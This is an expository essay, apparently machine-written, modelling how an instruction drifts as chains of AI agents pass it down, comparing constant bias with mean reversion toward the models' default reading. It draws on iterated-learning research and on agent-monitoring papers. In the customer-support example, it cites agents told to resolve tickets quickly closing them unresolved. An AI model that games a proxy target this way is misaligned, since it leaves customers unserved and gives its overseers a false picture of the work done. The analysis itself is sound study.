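# Does drift from an objective level off or keep growing? Mean reversion to a model's prior versus constant bias in chains of AI agents

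## Two models of drift along a chain

AI agents are language models that plan and act on a user's behalf, and developers often run them in hierarchies. A person instructs one agent, which divides the work and writes instructions for other agents, and those may do the same. Drift from the objective is the change in the instruction as agents pass it down, which leaves the agents at the bottom pursuing something other than what the person asked for. A single agent can also drift on a long task, because at each step it works from its own earlier account of the task.

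How serious drift becomes in a long chain depends on how errors accumulate from step to step, which can be modeled in two simple ways. Under constant bias, each step shifts the instruction by the same amount in the same direction, so the error grows for as long as the chain does. Under mean reversion, each step moves the instruction part of the way toward the AI's default reading, so the error levels off as the instruction approaches that reading.

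Suppose the head of customer support at a software company tells an AI manager to work through the backlog of tickets and stay with each one until the customer's problem is solved. The manager writes a brief for several regional managers, each regional manager writes one for its team leads, and so on down to the agents that answer customers. Each act of receiving, interpreting and passing on the instruction is a layer, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Along the way, "until the problem is solved" may become "promptly", and "promptly" may become a target for tickets closed per hour. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a possible result, in which an agent ordered to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved. They point out that this can happen even if the agents have no interests of their own, as long as the person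 cannot write the objective down completely, the agents read material the person never sees, or the person observes results without the reasoning behind them.

Deviation can be measured by the average time an agent would spend on a ticket if it followed the instruction as it stands at layer k. Suppose the head of support had about 120 minutes in mind. The deviation xₖ is the number of minutes by which the instruction at layer k falls short of that, so the objective is at 0, a hurried brief has a positive deviation, and an over-generous brief has a negative one. A model's default interpretation, or prior, is the reading it falls back on when the wording leaves room for interpretation. If the models in the chain, knowing only that the job is to handle support tickets, would write a brief that leads to 110 minutes a ticket, the default is at m = 10. The figures are illustrative, and real instructions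 can go wrong in many directions at once, but one dimension is enough to show where the two models of drift differ.

### The two recursions

A manager that always asks its subordinates to be slightly faster than its own instructions require, so as to leave itself some slack, produces constant bias. It shifts the brief by the same amount β whatever state the brief arrives in:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + β + eₖ₊₁

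Here e is noise, an independent random error at each layer with average zero and standard deviation σ. If x₀ = 0, then after n layers xₙ = nβ + (e₁ + … + eₙ). The errors average zero, so the average deviation is nβ. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance is nσ² and the spread, meaning the standard deviation across many such chains, is σ√n. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, and both its average and its spread grow without limit as n increases.

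A manager that composes its brief partly from the one it received and partly from its general idea of what a support brief contains produces mean reversion. Each layer closes a fixed share θ, the pull, of the gap between the instruction and the default:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + θ(m − xₖ) + eₖ₊₁

Bayes' rule also gives a weighted average of this kind in simple cases, when a reader treats the default as a prior belief and the message as noisy evidence.

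The solution is easiest to see by following the gap itself. Subtracting both sides from m gives m − xₖ₊₁ = φ(m − xₖ) − eₖ₊₁, where φ = 1 − θ is the retention, the share of the gap that a layer leaves in place. The gap starts at m and shrinks by the factor φ at each layer, so after n layers it averages φⁿm, and the average deviation is

m(1 − φⁿ)

Average drift rises toward m, the saturation level, and never passes it. An error from j layers back shrinks to a fraction φʲ of its original size, so the variance after n layers is the n-term sum σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + …), which equals σ²(1 − φ²ⁿ)/(1 − φ²). The standard deviation therefore stays below σ/√(1 − φ²) however long the chain. The half-life h is the number of layers in which half the remaining gap to m closes. Setting φʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / (−ln φ).

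The comparison uses β = 2 for the chain with constant bias, and m = 10 and θ = 0.2 for the mean-reverting chain. With these values, the first layer takes two minutes off each ticket on average in both chains. The spreads in the table assume σ = 1.

| Layer | Average deviation, constant bias | Average deviation, mean reversion | Spread, constant bias | Spread, mean reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
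| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

At layer 3 the averages differ by about a minute, which is less than the spread of either chain, so a single short hierarchy gives little evidence of which model it follows. The mean-reverting chain has a half-life of 3.1 layers, and by layer 10 it has drifted nearly nine tenths of the way to the prior. At layer 50 it still allows customers 110 minutes, while the chain with constant bias allows them 20 and would allow them none at layer 60. The allowance cannot fall below zero, so the bias cannot stay constant after that. On any scale that has an end, a claim of constant bias can apply only to some range.

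### One continuum

Mean reversion of this kind is a standard object in statistics. In the form xₖ₊₁ = θm + φxₖ + eₖ₊₁ it is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value is a constant plus a fraction of the last value plus noise. Its counterpart in continuous time is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which originally described the velocity of a particle under friction. BenTov (2026), in *Path-Integral Description of Stochastic Mechanics*, writes the change over a short time dt in a form equivalent to

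dx = θ(m − x)dt + σZ√dt

where Z is a standard normal random number. After a time t the average is m + (x₀ − m)e^(−θt), and the long-run spread is σ/√(2θ). The ceiling for the discrete chain, σ/√(1 − φ²), is the same thing as σ/√(2θ − θ²), so the two versions agree when the pull is weak. At θ = 0.2 they give 1.67σ and 1.58σ. Handoffs between agents come in whole numbers, which makes the discrete version the natural one for a hierarchy, while the continuous version suits an agent that runs for a long time without clear steps.

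Constant bias looks like a rival to all this, but it is a limiting case of it. Let θ shrink toward zero and let m recede toward infinity, keeping the product θm fixed. That product is the average push at the first layer, so call it β. The average deviation after n layers becomes

(β/θ)(1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ) ≈ nβ(1 − (n − 1)θ/2)

and the correction term vanishes with θ, leaving nβ. The spread tends to σ√n in the same way, because every power of φ in the series tends to 1. BenTov remarks that the limit may sound obvious but is confusing under the usual reading of the process. The confusion is understandable. If the pull weakens while the default stays where it is, the systematic drift simply disappears and only noise remains. Constant bias appears only when the default moves away as fast as the pull weakens.

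The intermediate cases matter more than the limit. If the first step stays at 2, with θ = 0.02 and m = 100 (a default of 20 minutes a ticket in the example), the average deviation is 18.3 at layer 10 and 63.6 at layer 50, compared with 20 and 100 under constant bias. The half-life is 34 layers. With θ = 0.002 and m = 1,000, the deviation at layer 50 is about 95 and the half-life is 346 layers. A hierarchy of ten agents with a weak pull toward a distant default would therefore be hard to tell from one with constant bias, even though its drift must eventually level off in the model. Whether drift levels off depends partly on how many half-lives the chain spans, and a ten-layer hierarchy gets no protection from a saturation level a hundred layers away.

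If θ were negative, each layer would push the instruction further from m the further away it already was, so the deviation would grow exponentially. Neither constant bias nor mean reversion covers errors that compound in this way.

### Correction, and two forces that look alike

Nothing in the chain so far pulls the instruction back toward what the head of support wanted. Suppose now that every layer also receives a copy of the original message, or that an auditor compares each brief with it, and that this removes a share γ of the current deviation. With all the influences together the recursion is

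xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + β + θ(m − xₖ) − γxₖ + eₖ₊₁

The saturation level is the deviation at which the average change is zero. Setting β + θ(m − x) − γx = 0 and solving for x gives

(β + θm)/(θ + γ)

The chain approaches this level with retention 1 − θ − γ, so correction shortens the half-life as well as lowering the level. (If θ + γ lies between 1 and 2 the chain overshoots and swings from side to side, but it still settles.)

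Any positive γ limits the drift from constant bias. In the example with β = 2 and no pull toward a default, the average deviation grows without limit if there is no correction, but it levels off at 20 minutes with a correction of 10% per layer and at 10 minutes with a correction of 20%. The same corrections reduce drift less in the mean-reverting chain, because the pull toward the default works against them. Its saturation level falls from 10 minutes to 6.7 with a correction of 10% and to 5 with a correction of 20%.

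The chain with β = 2 and γ = 0.2 has the recursion xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + 2 + eₖ₊₁. The chain with no correction, a pull of 0.2 and a default at 10 has the same recursion. BenTov notes more generally that reversion to a mean of m is the same process as reversion to zero under a constant drift of θm. Every mean-reversion figure in the table above would therefore fit a hierarchy in which managers steadily hurry their subordinates while an auditor steadily pulls them back, and would equally fit one with no auditor, in which the managers slide toward their usual idea of a support brief.

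In practice the two hierarchies behave very differently. If the auditor stops work, drift in the audited hierarchy starts to grow by two minutes a layer, while the other hierarchy doesn't change. If the head of support asks for 60 minutes a ticket instead of 120, the audited hierarchy settles at 50 minutes, still ten short of the objective. The hierarchy without an auditor settles at 110 minutes, as before. The phrase "mean reversion" covers both a pull toward the objective and a pull toward a model's default, and the two can produce the same curve for any one instruction.

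Papers on AI agents use it for both. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, model an agent that works under a contract, a set of rules that software checks while the agent runs. Their drift score D lies between 0 and 1. By default, it weights failures to comply with the rules at 0.6 and the difference between the agent's recent actions and those in a compliant reference session at 0.4. D changes according to dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW, where α is a natural rate of drift, γ is the rate at which the contract's recovery mechanism works and dW is a random increment. The score settles at an average of α/γ with variance σ²/(2γ). This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and Bhardwaj and colleagues call γ a mean-reversion rate, but it pulls the agent toward compliance rather than toward the agent's own default, which the model does not include. In the terms used here, their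 model is constant bias plus correction. Their design criterion is that γ should exceed α, which keeps the average score below 1. This is a weak requirement because 1 is the top of the scale, and even a recovery rate twice the drift rate leaves the average score at 0.5.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, arrive at the same structure from another direction. They analyze systems in which an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, directs several workers, and the agents improve by writing lessons into a shared memory. Their error V is the shortfall from the best attainable performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. When every lesson enters the memory unchecked, useful lessons remove a share γ of the error at each update and unfounded ones add an average load ν. In the simplest case

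Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)Vₜ + ν

which is the combined recursion with θ = 0 and β = ν. After T updates the error is (1 − γ)ᵀV₀ + (ν/γ)(1 − (1 − γ)ᵀ), and it settles at ν/γ. Chen and colleagues are careful about what this establishes. Their basic assumption only limits the error from above, so ν/γ is a ceiling that some systems reach and others may stay under. To show that error must persist they need a further assumption, that harmful lessons keep arriving at a rate bounded away from zero. They suggest testing it by regressing the next error on the current one.

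That kind of regression shows whether a restoring force exists, but not its target. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fit the turn-to-turn change in a conversation's divergence D as a + bD and take −a/b as the equilibrium. If a chain followed the combined recursion, a would equal β + θm and b would equal −(θ + γ), so the fit would recover these two sums but not the separate values of β, θ, m and γ.

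Correction (γ > 0) also requires something at each layer to carry information about the objective. A theorem by Chen and colleagues shows why careful reading of the text is no substitute. They construct two environments in which the agents produce the same text with the same probabilities, but a lesson that reduces the error in one environment raises it in the other. A gate that accepts or rejects lessons based only on the text must behave identically in both, so it cannot lower the expected error in both at once, however intelligent it is. If the starting error is at most ½, then after any number of updates the expected error in at least one environment is no lower than it was at the start, though which environment that is may depend on the number of updates. A gate that has access to the actual error accepts only the helpful lessons and drives the error to zero.

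Accepting every lesson takes the expected error to ½ in both environments because of mean reversion. If helpful and harmful lessons each arrive with probability μ, and a helpful lesson moves the error a share κ of the way toward 0 while a harmful one moves it the same share toward 1, the expected error follows Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2κμ)Vₜ + κμ. The fixed point of this equation is ½.

The theorem is about memory in a team of agents, but a manager halfway down the support hierarchy is in much the same position if it sees only the brief from above. "Close tickets promptly" could be a faithful copy of a request for speed or what is left of a distorted request for thoroughness, and the manager can't tell which by rereading it. Chen and colleagues allow an exception for texts whose correctness can be checked from the text alone, such as a fully checkable proof, but this doesn't cover briefs about support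 tickets.

### The formula for lost intent

A different formula often stands in for both models in discussions of long chains. If each handoff preserves the person's intent with probability 1 − ε, the share of intent lost after k handoffs is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Darapaneni and colleagues use this model to describe the losses that come with delegation along a chain, which they call agency costs. With ε = 0.03, a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of the original intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. They present the model as conceptual and do not estimate ε from any real system.

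People tend to read the formula as a warning that errors compound without limit. Its structure is closer to the opposite. Write Lₖ for the share lost after k handoffs. The next handoff can lose only what is left, so

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ + ε(1 − Lₖ)

This is the mean-reverting recursion with pull ε and default 1. Each handoff loses less than the one before, so the curve flattens, but it flattens at total loss. At ε = 0.03 the half-life is about 23 handoffs, the loss after 50 is 78%, and the loss after 100 is 95%. Over the first few handoffs the curve is almost the straight line kε, which gives 15% at five and 30% at ten, and this is presumably why it is mistaken for steady accumulation. Whether it is good news that drift levels off depends on the level it reaches.

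The formula assumes that lost intent never returns. If each handoff instead recovers a share γ of the lost intent, the loss levels off at ε/(ε + γ). With ε = 0.03, the long-run loss is half the intent when γ is 3% and a tenth when γ is 27%. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain verify against an independent source, which would make γ positive at that point. To limit the consequences of drift, they also recommend that each agent delegate no more authority than it received. The damage at the bottom then cannot exceed the scope the person granted at the top, however much the instruction has changed.

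The formula's accuracy also depends on how ε is defined. If ε is the chance that a handoff fails given that all the earlier ones succeeded, the multiplication is exact. If it is the average failure rate of a single handoff, the multiplication assumes that failures are independent, and the evidence is against that. In an experiment with 18,000 two-agent handoffs, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two instances of the same model both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either one failed. Replacing one instance with a different model weakened the association. When failures cluster, a chain in which every handoff must succeed does so more often than the product of the separate success rates implies, so a calculation from average rates overstates the loss. It is uncertain how far this applies to the gradual rewording of an instruction, because the agents in the experiment either met a contract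 or broke it.

### Bounded distance and lost information

Judged by distance alone, mean reversion is milder than constant bias. From the same first step, it keeps the average chain closer to the objective at every later layer, and the difference grows without limit. If the support operation starts to lose customers once the deviation passes 15 minutes, constant bias takes the average chain past that point at layer 8. The mean-reverting chain settles around 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.67, so 15 minutes is three standard deviations above its mean. With normally distributed noise, the probability of exceeding that at any given late layer is about 0.1%.

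The two models compare differently when we measure how much of the original instruction survives. Suppose one head of support wants 120 minutes a ticket and another wants 60, and both send their instructions down the same kind of chain. Constant bias shifts both by nβ, so after ten layers the briefs average 100 and 40 minutes and still differ by 60. In the mean-reverting chain, both instructions approach 110 minutes, and the difference between them is multiplied by φ at every layer. It falls to 6.4 minutes after ten layers, 0.7 after twenty, and less than a thousandth of a minute after fifty. By then the agents at the bottom are doing what they would have done without any specific instruction. The share of the difference lost after n layers is 1 − φⁿ, which is the lost-intent formula with θ in place of ε.

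The two models differ more clearly once noise is included. Under constant bias, the spread of the noise grows as σ√n, so the difference between two instructions slowly becomes harder to detect as the chain grows. With σ = 1, a difference of 60 minutes is still more than eight times the spread at layer 50. Under mean reversion, the noise stays bounded while the difference decays exponentially, and by layer 20 the remaining difference is less than half the spread.

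This is why a known bias can be corrected but a strong reversion in a long chain can't. A head of support who wants 120 minutes a ticket and knows that each layer takes off two can ask for 140 minutes when there are ten layers and 160 when there are twenty. To get the same result from the mean-reverting chain, the request has to start at a deviation of −m(φ⁻ⁿ − 1). With ten layers that means asking for 203 minutes, which is odd but possible. With twenty it means asking for 977 minutes, more than sixteen hours, and an agent that received that instruction would probably take it for a mistake. Recovering the original from the final brief doesn't solve the problem either, because it multiplies the noise by φ⁻ⁿ, which is 9 at ten layers and 87 at twenty.

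The advantage of constant bias depends on knowing β, however, and here the clustering of failures in copies of one model is a drawback. An error that every copy makes in the same direction doesn't average out like noise. It becomes part of the bias, and it differs from one model to the next. If the estimate of β is off by half a minute, the subtraction is off by n/2 minutes, which is 25 minutes at layer 50. Under mean reversion, an error in the estimate of m never puts the prediction off by more than the error's own size. So constant bias preserves what the person asked for, but the result can be far off, by a distance that gets harder to predict as the chain lengthens. Mean reversion gives a predictable result that depends less and less on the request.

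How much the erasure matters depends on the request, because m is the distance between the models' default and a particular objective. If someone wants roughly what the models would do anyway, m is near zero and mean reversion helps by correcting the noise that each layer adds. But m is large for a person with an odd but deliberate requirement, and the chain replaces that requirement with common practice. The agents' behavior still looks sensible to anyone who does not know what the original message said.

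Correction affects the difference between instructions more than it affects the distances from the objective. Suppose each layer closes a share θ of the gap to the default and a share γ of the gap to the original objective. The brief then settles at an average of the two, with weights θ and γ, and a share γ/(θ + γ) of the difference between any two instructions survives however long the chain is. With θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the two heads of support end up with 113 and 93 minutes, so a third of the original difference remains. Without correction, none would. With γ = 0.8 and θ still at 0.2, each layer disregards the brief from above and writes its own from the original message and the default, so four fifths of the difference survives whether the chain has one handoff or many.

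## Why a chain of interpreters might revert to its prior

The mean-reverting recursion takes the pull θ as given, but research on memory offers one reason to expect it. Since the 1930s, psychologists have run experiments in which each person reproduces a picture or story from memory and the next person sees only the reproduction. In *How memory biases affect information transmission*, Xu and Griffiths modeled this process mathematically, then tested the model on people who reproduced the widths of drawn fish. They assumed that each person combines what they see with what they already expect, in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. The result is an AR(1) process centered on what people expect. The derivation requires only a noisy message and a reader with expectations, so it applies equally to an agent reading a brief.

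### How ambiguity sets the pull

Suppose an agent in the support hierarchy reads a brief and has to work out how much time per ticket the sender had in mind. Let μ be the deviation the sender intended. From its general idea of support work, the agent expects μ to follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ₀. The brief expresses μ imperfectly, so the value x that it suggests varies around μ with standard deviation σₓ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities. The posterior, meaning the probability the agent should give to each μ after reading x, is therefore proportional to

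exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σₓ²)) × exp(−(μ − m)²/(2σ₀²))

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (x − μ)/σₓ² = (μ − m)/σ₀². Solving for μ gives

λx + (1 − λ)m, with λ = 1/(1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

This is a weighted average of the message and the default, and the weight λ on the message depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The posterior variance is λσₓ².

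In the basic version of the model, the agent draws its own reading at random from the posterior and writes a new brief, which expresses that reading with the same noise σₓ. Two independent errors enter at each layer, with variances λσₓ² and σₓ², so

xₖ₊₁ = λxₖ + (1 − λ)m + eₖ₊₁

where e has variance (1 + λ)σₓ². This is the mean-reverting recursion with retention φ = λ and pull θ = σₓ²/(σₓ² + σ₀²).

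A precise brief such as "About two hours a ticket" might leave an uncertainty of σₓ = 2 minutes, while a vague one such as "Take the time each customer needs" might leave σₓ = 20 minutes. Suppose the agents' expectations have a spread of σ₀ = 10 minutes around the default, which is again 10 minutes short of the objective.

| Noise in the brief (σₓ) | Weight on the brief (λ) | Pull (θ) | Half-life in layers | Average deviation at layer 1 | At layer 3 | At layer 10 |
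|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.96 | 0.04 | 17.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 minutes | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 minutes | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The first reader of the vague brief moves eight of the ten minutes toward the default, while ten layers with the precise brief cover only a third of the distance. All three chains have the same saturation level, m, so ambiguity affects only how fast a chain approaches it. The agents' own expectations matter as much as the wording. If σ₀ were 100 minutes instead of 10, a brief with σₓ = 5 would produce a pull of only 0.25%.

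The level is an average over many chains, and any one chain keeps moving around it. The long-run variance is σₓ² + σ₀², so late briefs vary as much as if each sender had picked an intention from the prior and then written it down. The spread is about 10 minutes for the precise brief and 22 for the vague one. Xu and Griffiths note that it is smaller if each reader takes the most probable value instead of a random draw, or reproduces its reading without error. Either change leaves the mean at m. If readers do both, the noise disappears and every chain converges to exactly m.

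More detail in the brief also lowers the pull. If a brief contains L independent indications of what the sender wants, each with noise σₓ, the variance of their average is σₓ²/L. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, show that with any fixed L the average still converges exponentially to the default. It can stay close to the original forever if L grows slightly faster than the layer number. The share of the original gap that survives is the product of the retentions at all layers, and this stays above zero only if the pulls have a finite sum. Pulls that shrink like 1/k add up to infinity, while pulls that shrink like 1/k¹⋅¹ do not. (Repeating one sentence L times does not help, because the indications have to err independently.)

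Much slower growth, roughly logarithmic, is enough if each agent learns from a randomly chosen earlier agent, possibly the originator, instead of from its immediate predecessor. It is also enough if there are finitely many possible readings. An instruction that picks one of a few distinct options is therefore easier to preserve over a very long chain than a number on a continuous scale.

### The general result

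Most instructions are not single numbers, but *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, by Griffiths and Kalish, proves a result that covers hypotheses of any kind. In the paper, a hypothesis h is a language and the data d are sentences, but h could also be a reading of an instruction and d the text of a brief. Each learner sees data from the previous one, samples a hypothesis with its posterior probability P(h|d), and produces new data with probabilities P(d|h). All learners share the prior P(h) and know how hypotheses generate data. Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner holds h converges to P(h) as the chain gets longer, whatever data the first learner saw.

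The proof shows that if one learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the next learner's is too. Suppose one learner holds each h with probability P(h). The data it produces then have overall probability P(d), the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The next learner adopts h with probability equal to the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule each term equals P(d|h)P(h), and since P(d|h) adds up to 1 over all possible data, the sum is P(h). The learners form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. By a standard result, such a chain approaches the distribution that stays the same from one step to the next, here the prior, from any starting point, as long as every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not move in a fixed cycle.

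Griffiths and Kalish also point out that the chain is a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm for drawing samples from a joint distribution of several quantities when direct sampling is hard. It updates one quantity at a time, drawing each from its distribution given the current values of the others, and after enough rounds the draws follow the joint distribution. In a chain of learners, each learner draws h given d when reading and d given h when writing. The original message is only the starting value, and a Gibbs sampler gives correct results because the influence of its starting value fades. Under standard measures of distance, this influence fades geometrically, as in the Gaussian case.

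Their example with two languages shows what this looks like when readings are discrete. Suppose a support brief can mean either "be fast" or "be thorough", and the agents' prior gives "be fast" a probability α = 0.7. A share s of briefs fit both readings equally well. The others point to one reading, and with probability ε it is the wrong one. From the transition probabilities that Griffiths and Kalish derive, the probability pₖ that the agent at layer k reads the brief as "be fast" follows

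pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + θ(α − pₖ)

This is mean reversion again, with a pull that depends on s, ε and α. If half the briefs are ambiguous and 5% of the rest are misleading, θ is 0.61. If none are ambiguous and 1% are misleading, it is 0.05. An individual chain stays with one reading for a while and then jumps to the other, and only the average over many chains follows a smooth curve. If s and ε are both zero, the pull is zero too, and the chain keeps its starting reading forever, a state Griffiths and Kalish call a sink.

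They suggest treating the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, rather than as a belief the learner holds in advance. The prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to arrive at than another. On this reading, the theorem can apply to a language model whether or not the model has anything like beliefs.

If the theorem's assumptions hold, a developer can predict the saturation level by asking the agents for a support brief many times, with no specific objective, and averaging the results. But Smith (2025) states in *Iterated Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on this research, that outcomes match the learners' priors exactly only in some restricted cases.

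### Choosing the most probable reading

An agent that has to act on one reading may choose the most likely one instead of sampling. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that cultural transmission can then magnify weak biases into strong regularities.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths give a small example in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. A language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which makes 256 possible languages. Four of these are fully regular, meaning that all meanings share a class. The learners' prior favors regularity only slightly, giving each fully regular language a probability of 0.58% and each fully irregular one 0.34%. Every learner sees some examples, 5% of them wrong, and adopts the most probable language. In the long run, the four fully regular languages have a combined probability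 of 58% when each learner sees ten examples and 84% when each sees three, compared with 2.3% under the prior.

A learner who maximizes exaggerates a slight preference because it acts on that preference every time the evidence doesn't settle the choice, while a learner who samples does so only slightly more than half the time. Dowman and colleagues found that the strength of the preference often doesn't affect the outcome, which depends mainly on how the prior ranks the languages. The review *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly suggests that the strength of a learning bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across human languages.

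In the two-reading example, if half the briefs are ambiguous and 5% of the rest are misleading, maximizing agents in the long run choose "be fast" about 95% of the time, for any prior between 50% and 95%. But maximizing can also hide the agents' preference. If no briefs are ambiguous and 5% are misleading, the agents choose "be fast" 50% of the time over the same range of priors. Each brief is clear enough to override their preference, so the reading changes only when a brief is misleading, which is equally likely in both directions.

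In the Gaussian chain, maximizing left the mean unchanged because the peak of a normal distribution is also its mean. With a lopsided prior, the peak and the mean differ, and Griffiths and Kalish's analysis suggests that the chain settles around the peak, with more variation when readings change often from one learner to the next. So for agents that maximize, a prediction should start from the reading they rank highest, not from the average of their uninstructed briefs. It should also account for how often briefs leave the choice open and how often they mislead.

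### Interpreters with different priors

If a hierarchy combines models from several developers, its layers do not share a prior. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) simulated 100,000 chains of learners with different priors. Each learner saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule, and produced ten more for the next learner. Half the learners expected 9% of sentences to follow the rule and needed a lot of evidence to change their minds. The other half expected 67% and were easily persuaded. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27%.

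The pull explains the number. The stubborn learners' prior carries as much weight as eleven sentences, against the ten they see, so their pull is 11/21, or 0.52. The flexible learners' prior is worth three sentences, which makes their pull 3/13, or 0.23. If each layer is equally likely to be of either type, the average change is zero at

(θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂)/(θ₁ + θ₂)

which gives 27%. Each default counts in proportion to its pull, so the interpreters that pay least attention to the message have the most influence on where the chain settles.

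The output also depends on which agent wrote last. In the same simulation, the stubborn learners in the mixed chain followed the rule in 17.5% of their sentences and the flexible ones in 36%. In a hierarchy with a fixed order, a stubborn agent therefore affects the output more at the bottom than near the top, because later layers partly erase the influence of earlier ones.

Navarro and colleagues also simulated jurors who each see the previous juror's vote. Some ignore it and favor the plaintiff with probability 40%. The others start with a 60% probability of favoring the plaintiff but give the previous vote a lot of weight. When the two types are equally common, the chain settles at 43%, close to the 40% of the jurors who ignore the previous vote.

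When all the jurors are impressionable, the share of votes for the plaintiff rises to 67%, above the 60% that each of them started with. The theorem doesn't guarantee 60% here, even though these jurors sample from their posteriors, because they treat another juror's vote as fresh evidence. All of them heard the same trial, so they are counting it twice. An agent could make a similar mistake if it took a manager's guess at the objective as independent confirmation of its own guess.

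Some mixtures are harder to work out. In a third simulation, learners sorted eight objects into two categories. Mixing learners who generalized broadly with learners who generalized narrowly had a large effect on the sizes of the categories but hardly any on whether similar objects ended up together, a difference Navarro and colleagues had not expected. In the longer journal version, they report that chains also depart from the prior when learners share it but disagree about how messages are produced. In the Gaussian chain, such disagreement would leave the average at the shared default and change only the speed and the spread. Smith lists mixed populations as an open question.

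To predict the level for a mixed hierarchy, a developer thus needs to know each model's pull as well as its default. Uninstructed briefs reveal only the default. To estimate the pull, the developer would have to give each model briefs that ask for different things and measure how closely its output follows them.

### Evidence from outside the chain

Agents that handle tickets also see customers and their problems. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem does not account for this, because it assumes that observing the world does not by itself make one hypothesis more likely than another. Perfors and Navarro (2011) dropped that assumption in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* and found that the chain then converges approximately to the average posterior that learners would reach from the prior and their observations of the world. The approximation holds only if each learner's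 observations support about the same conclusions as the average sample.

They tested the idea with 36 squares of different sizes and shades. In chains of twenty people, each participant learned made-up words for the squares and passed their own version to the next. The final words mostly divided the squares by size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and by shade when the shades did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the words scored about 0.7 against the division that followed the clusters and less than 0.1 against the other. Each condition had only two chains, but all four chains went the predicted way.

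The Gaussian model shows what this means for the level. Suppose that every agent also receives fresh evidence pointing to a deviation v, with noise σᵥ, and averages it with the message and the default according to their precisions (one over the variance). The chain settles at

(m/σ₀² + v/σᵥ²)/(1/σ₀² + 1/σᵥ²)

The level does not depend on σₓ, the noise in the briefs. It is what an agent would conclude from the default and the outside evidence if it received no brief. This is the Gaussian version of Perfors and Navarro's result.

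If the evidence is about the objective itself, v is 0 and the evidence is equivalent to the correction γ. With σ₀ = 10 and a default 10 minutes from the objective, evidence with σᵥ = 10 halves the saturation level to 5 minutes, and evidence with σᵥ = 5 lowers it to 2. But tickets show how long problems usually take, which may differ from how long the head of support wants agents to spend. If the typical time in the tickets is 80 minutes, v is 40, and with σᵥ = 10 the chain settles at a deviation of 25. The agents would then allow 95 minutes a ticket, which is closer to the time problems usually take but further from the requested 120 than the 110 they would have allowed without the evidence.

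### Changes relative to the last version

All these chains level off because each interpreter compares the message with something fixed, such as an expectation or a set of facts. Constant bias naturally results when interpreters can compare the message only with the previous version.

Safety margins can compound as an estimate is passed along. Suppose an engineer estimates that a job will take 100 hours, and each manager who passes on the estimate adds 10% to be safe. After ten managers, the estimate is 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259 hours. The growth is faster than linear because the first margin adds 10 hours and the tenth adds almost 24. A fixed margin of 10 hours per manager would have given 200. On a logarithmic scale, the 10% margin is a constant bias of ln 1.1, or about 0.095 per manager. In hours, it is the case of negative θ, in which deviations grow at each step. If every manager applied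 the 10% to the engineer's figure instead of the last one, the estimate would be 110 hours after each manager.

A prior can stop the compounding only if it is strong enough. Suppose each manager adds the margin and then averages the result with a personal expectation that such jobs take 150 hours, giving the expectation a weight θ. The estimate follows

Eₖ₊₁ = 1.1(1 − θ)Eₖ + 150θ

With θ = 0.2, the estimate levels off at 250 hours, well above both the engineer's figure and what any manager expects. With θ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.045, so the estimate grows without limit even though every manager has a prior. The estimate settles only if the pull exceeds 1/11, about 9%.

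Constant bias can also come from Bayesian reading, if the prior favors a direction but no particular value. Suppose an agent considers an allowance one minute shorter about 8% more likely, anywhere on the scale. The logarithm of its prior is then a straight line with slope b = 0.08 per minute of deviation. Combining this prior with a normal message gives a posterior centered on x + bσₓ², so each layer shifts the brief by β = bσₓ², however far it has already moved. With σₓ = 5, the shift is 2 minutes a layer. No prior can keep rising like this forever, because its total probability would be infinite. But over a limited range, a normal prior whose mean is many standard deviations away has much the same shape, which is the earlier case of a weak pull toward a distant default.

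Ambiguity makes that kind of bias worse, since β grows with σₓ², but the size of a deliberate margin does not depend on how clear the brief is. If agents with a default at m also each take off a fixed β, their chain settles at m + β/θ, and θ is small when the brief is clear. With β = 2 and the values in the table above, the saturation level is 12.5 minutes for the vague brief and 62 for the precise one. The chain with the precise brief approaches its level slowly, but by layer 10 it has already drifted 20 minutes on average, compared with 12.5 for the vague brief and 3.2 for the precise brief without the margin.

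## How data can tell the two models apart

Suppose a developer tests a hierarchy of support agents, records the time allowance in every brief, and wants to know whether the drift will level off in a longer hierarchy. Both models may fit the tested layers yet forecast very different drift in later layers.

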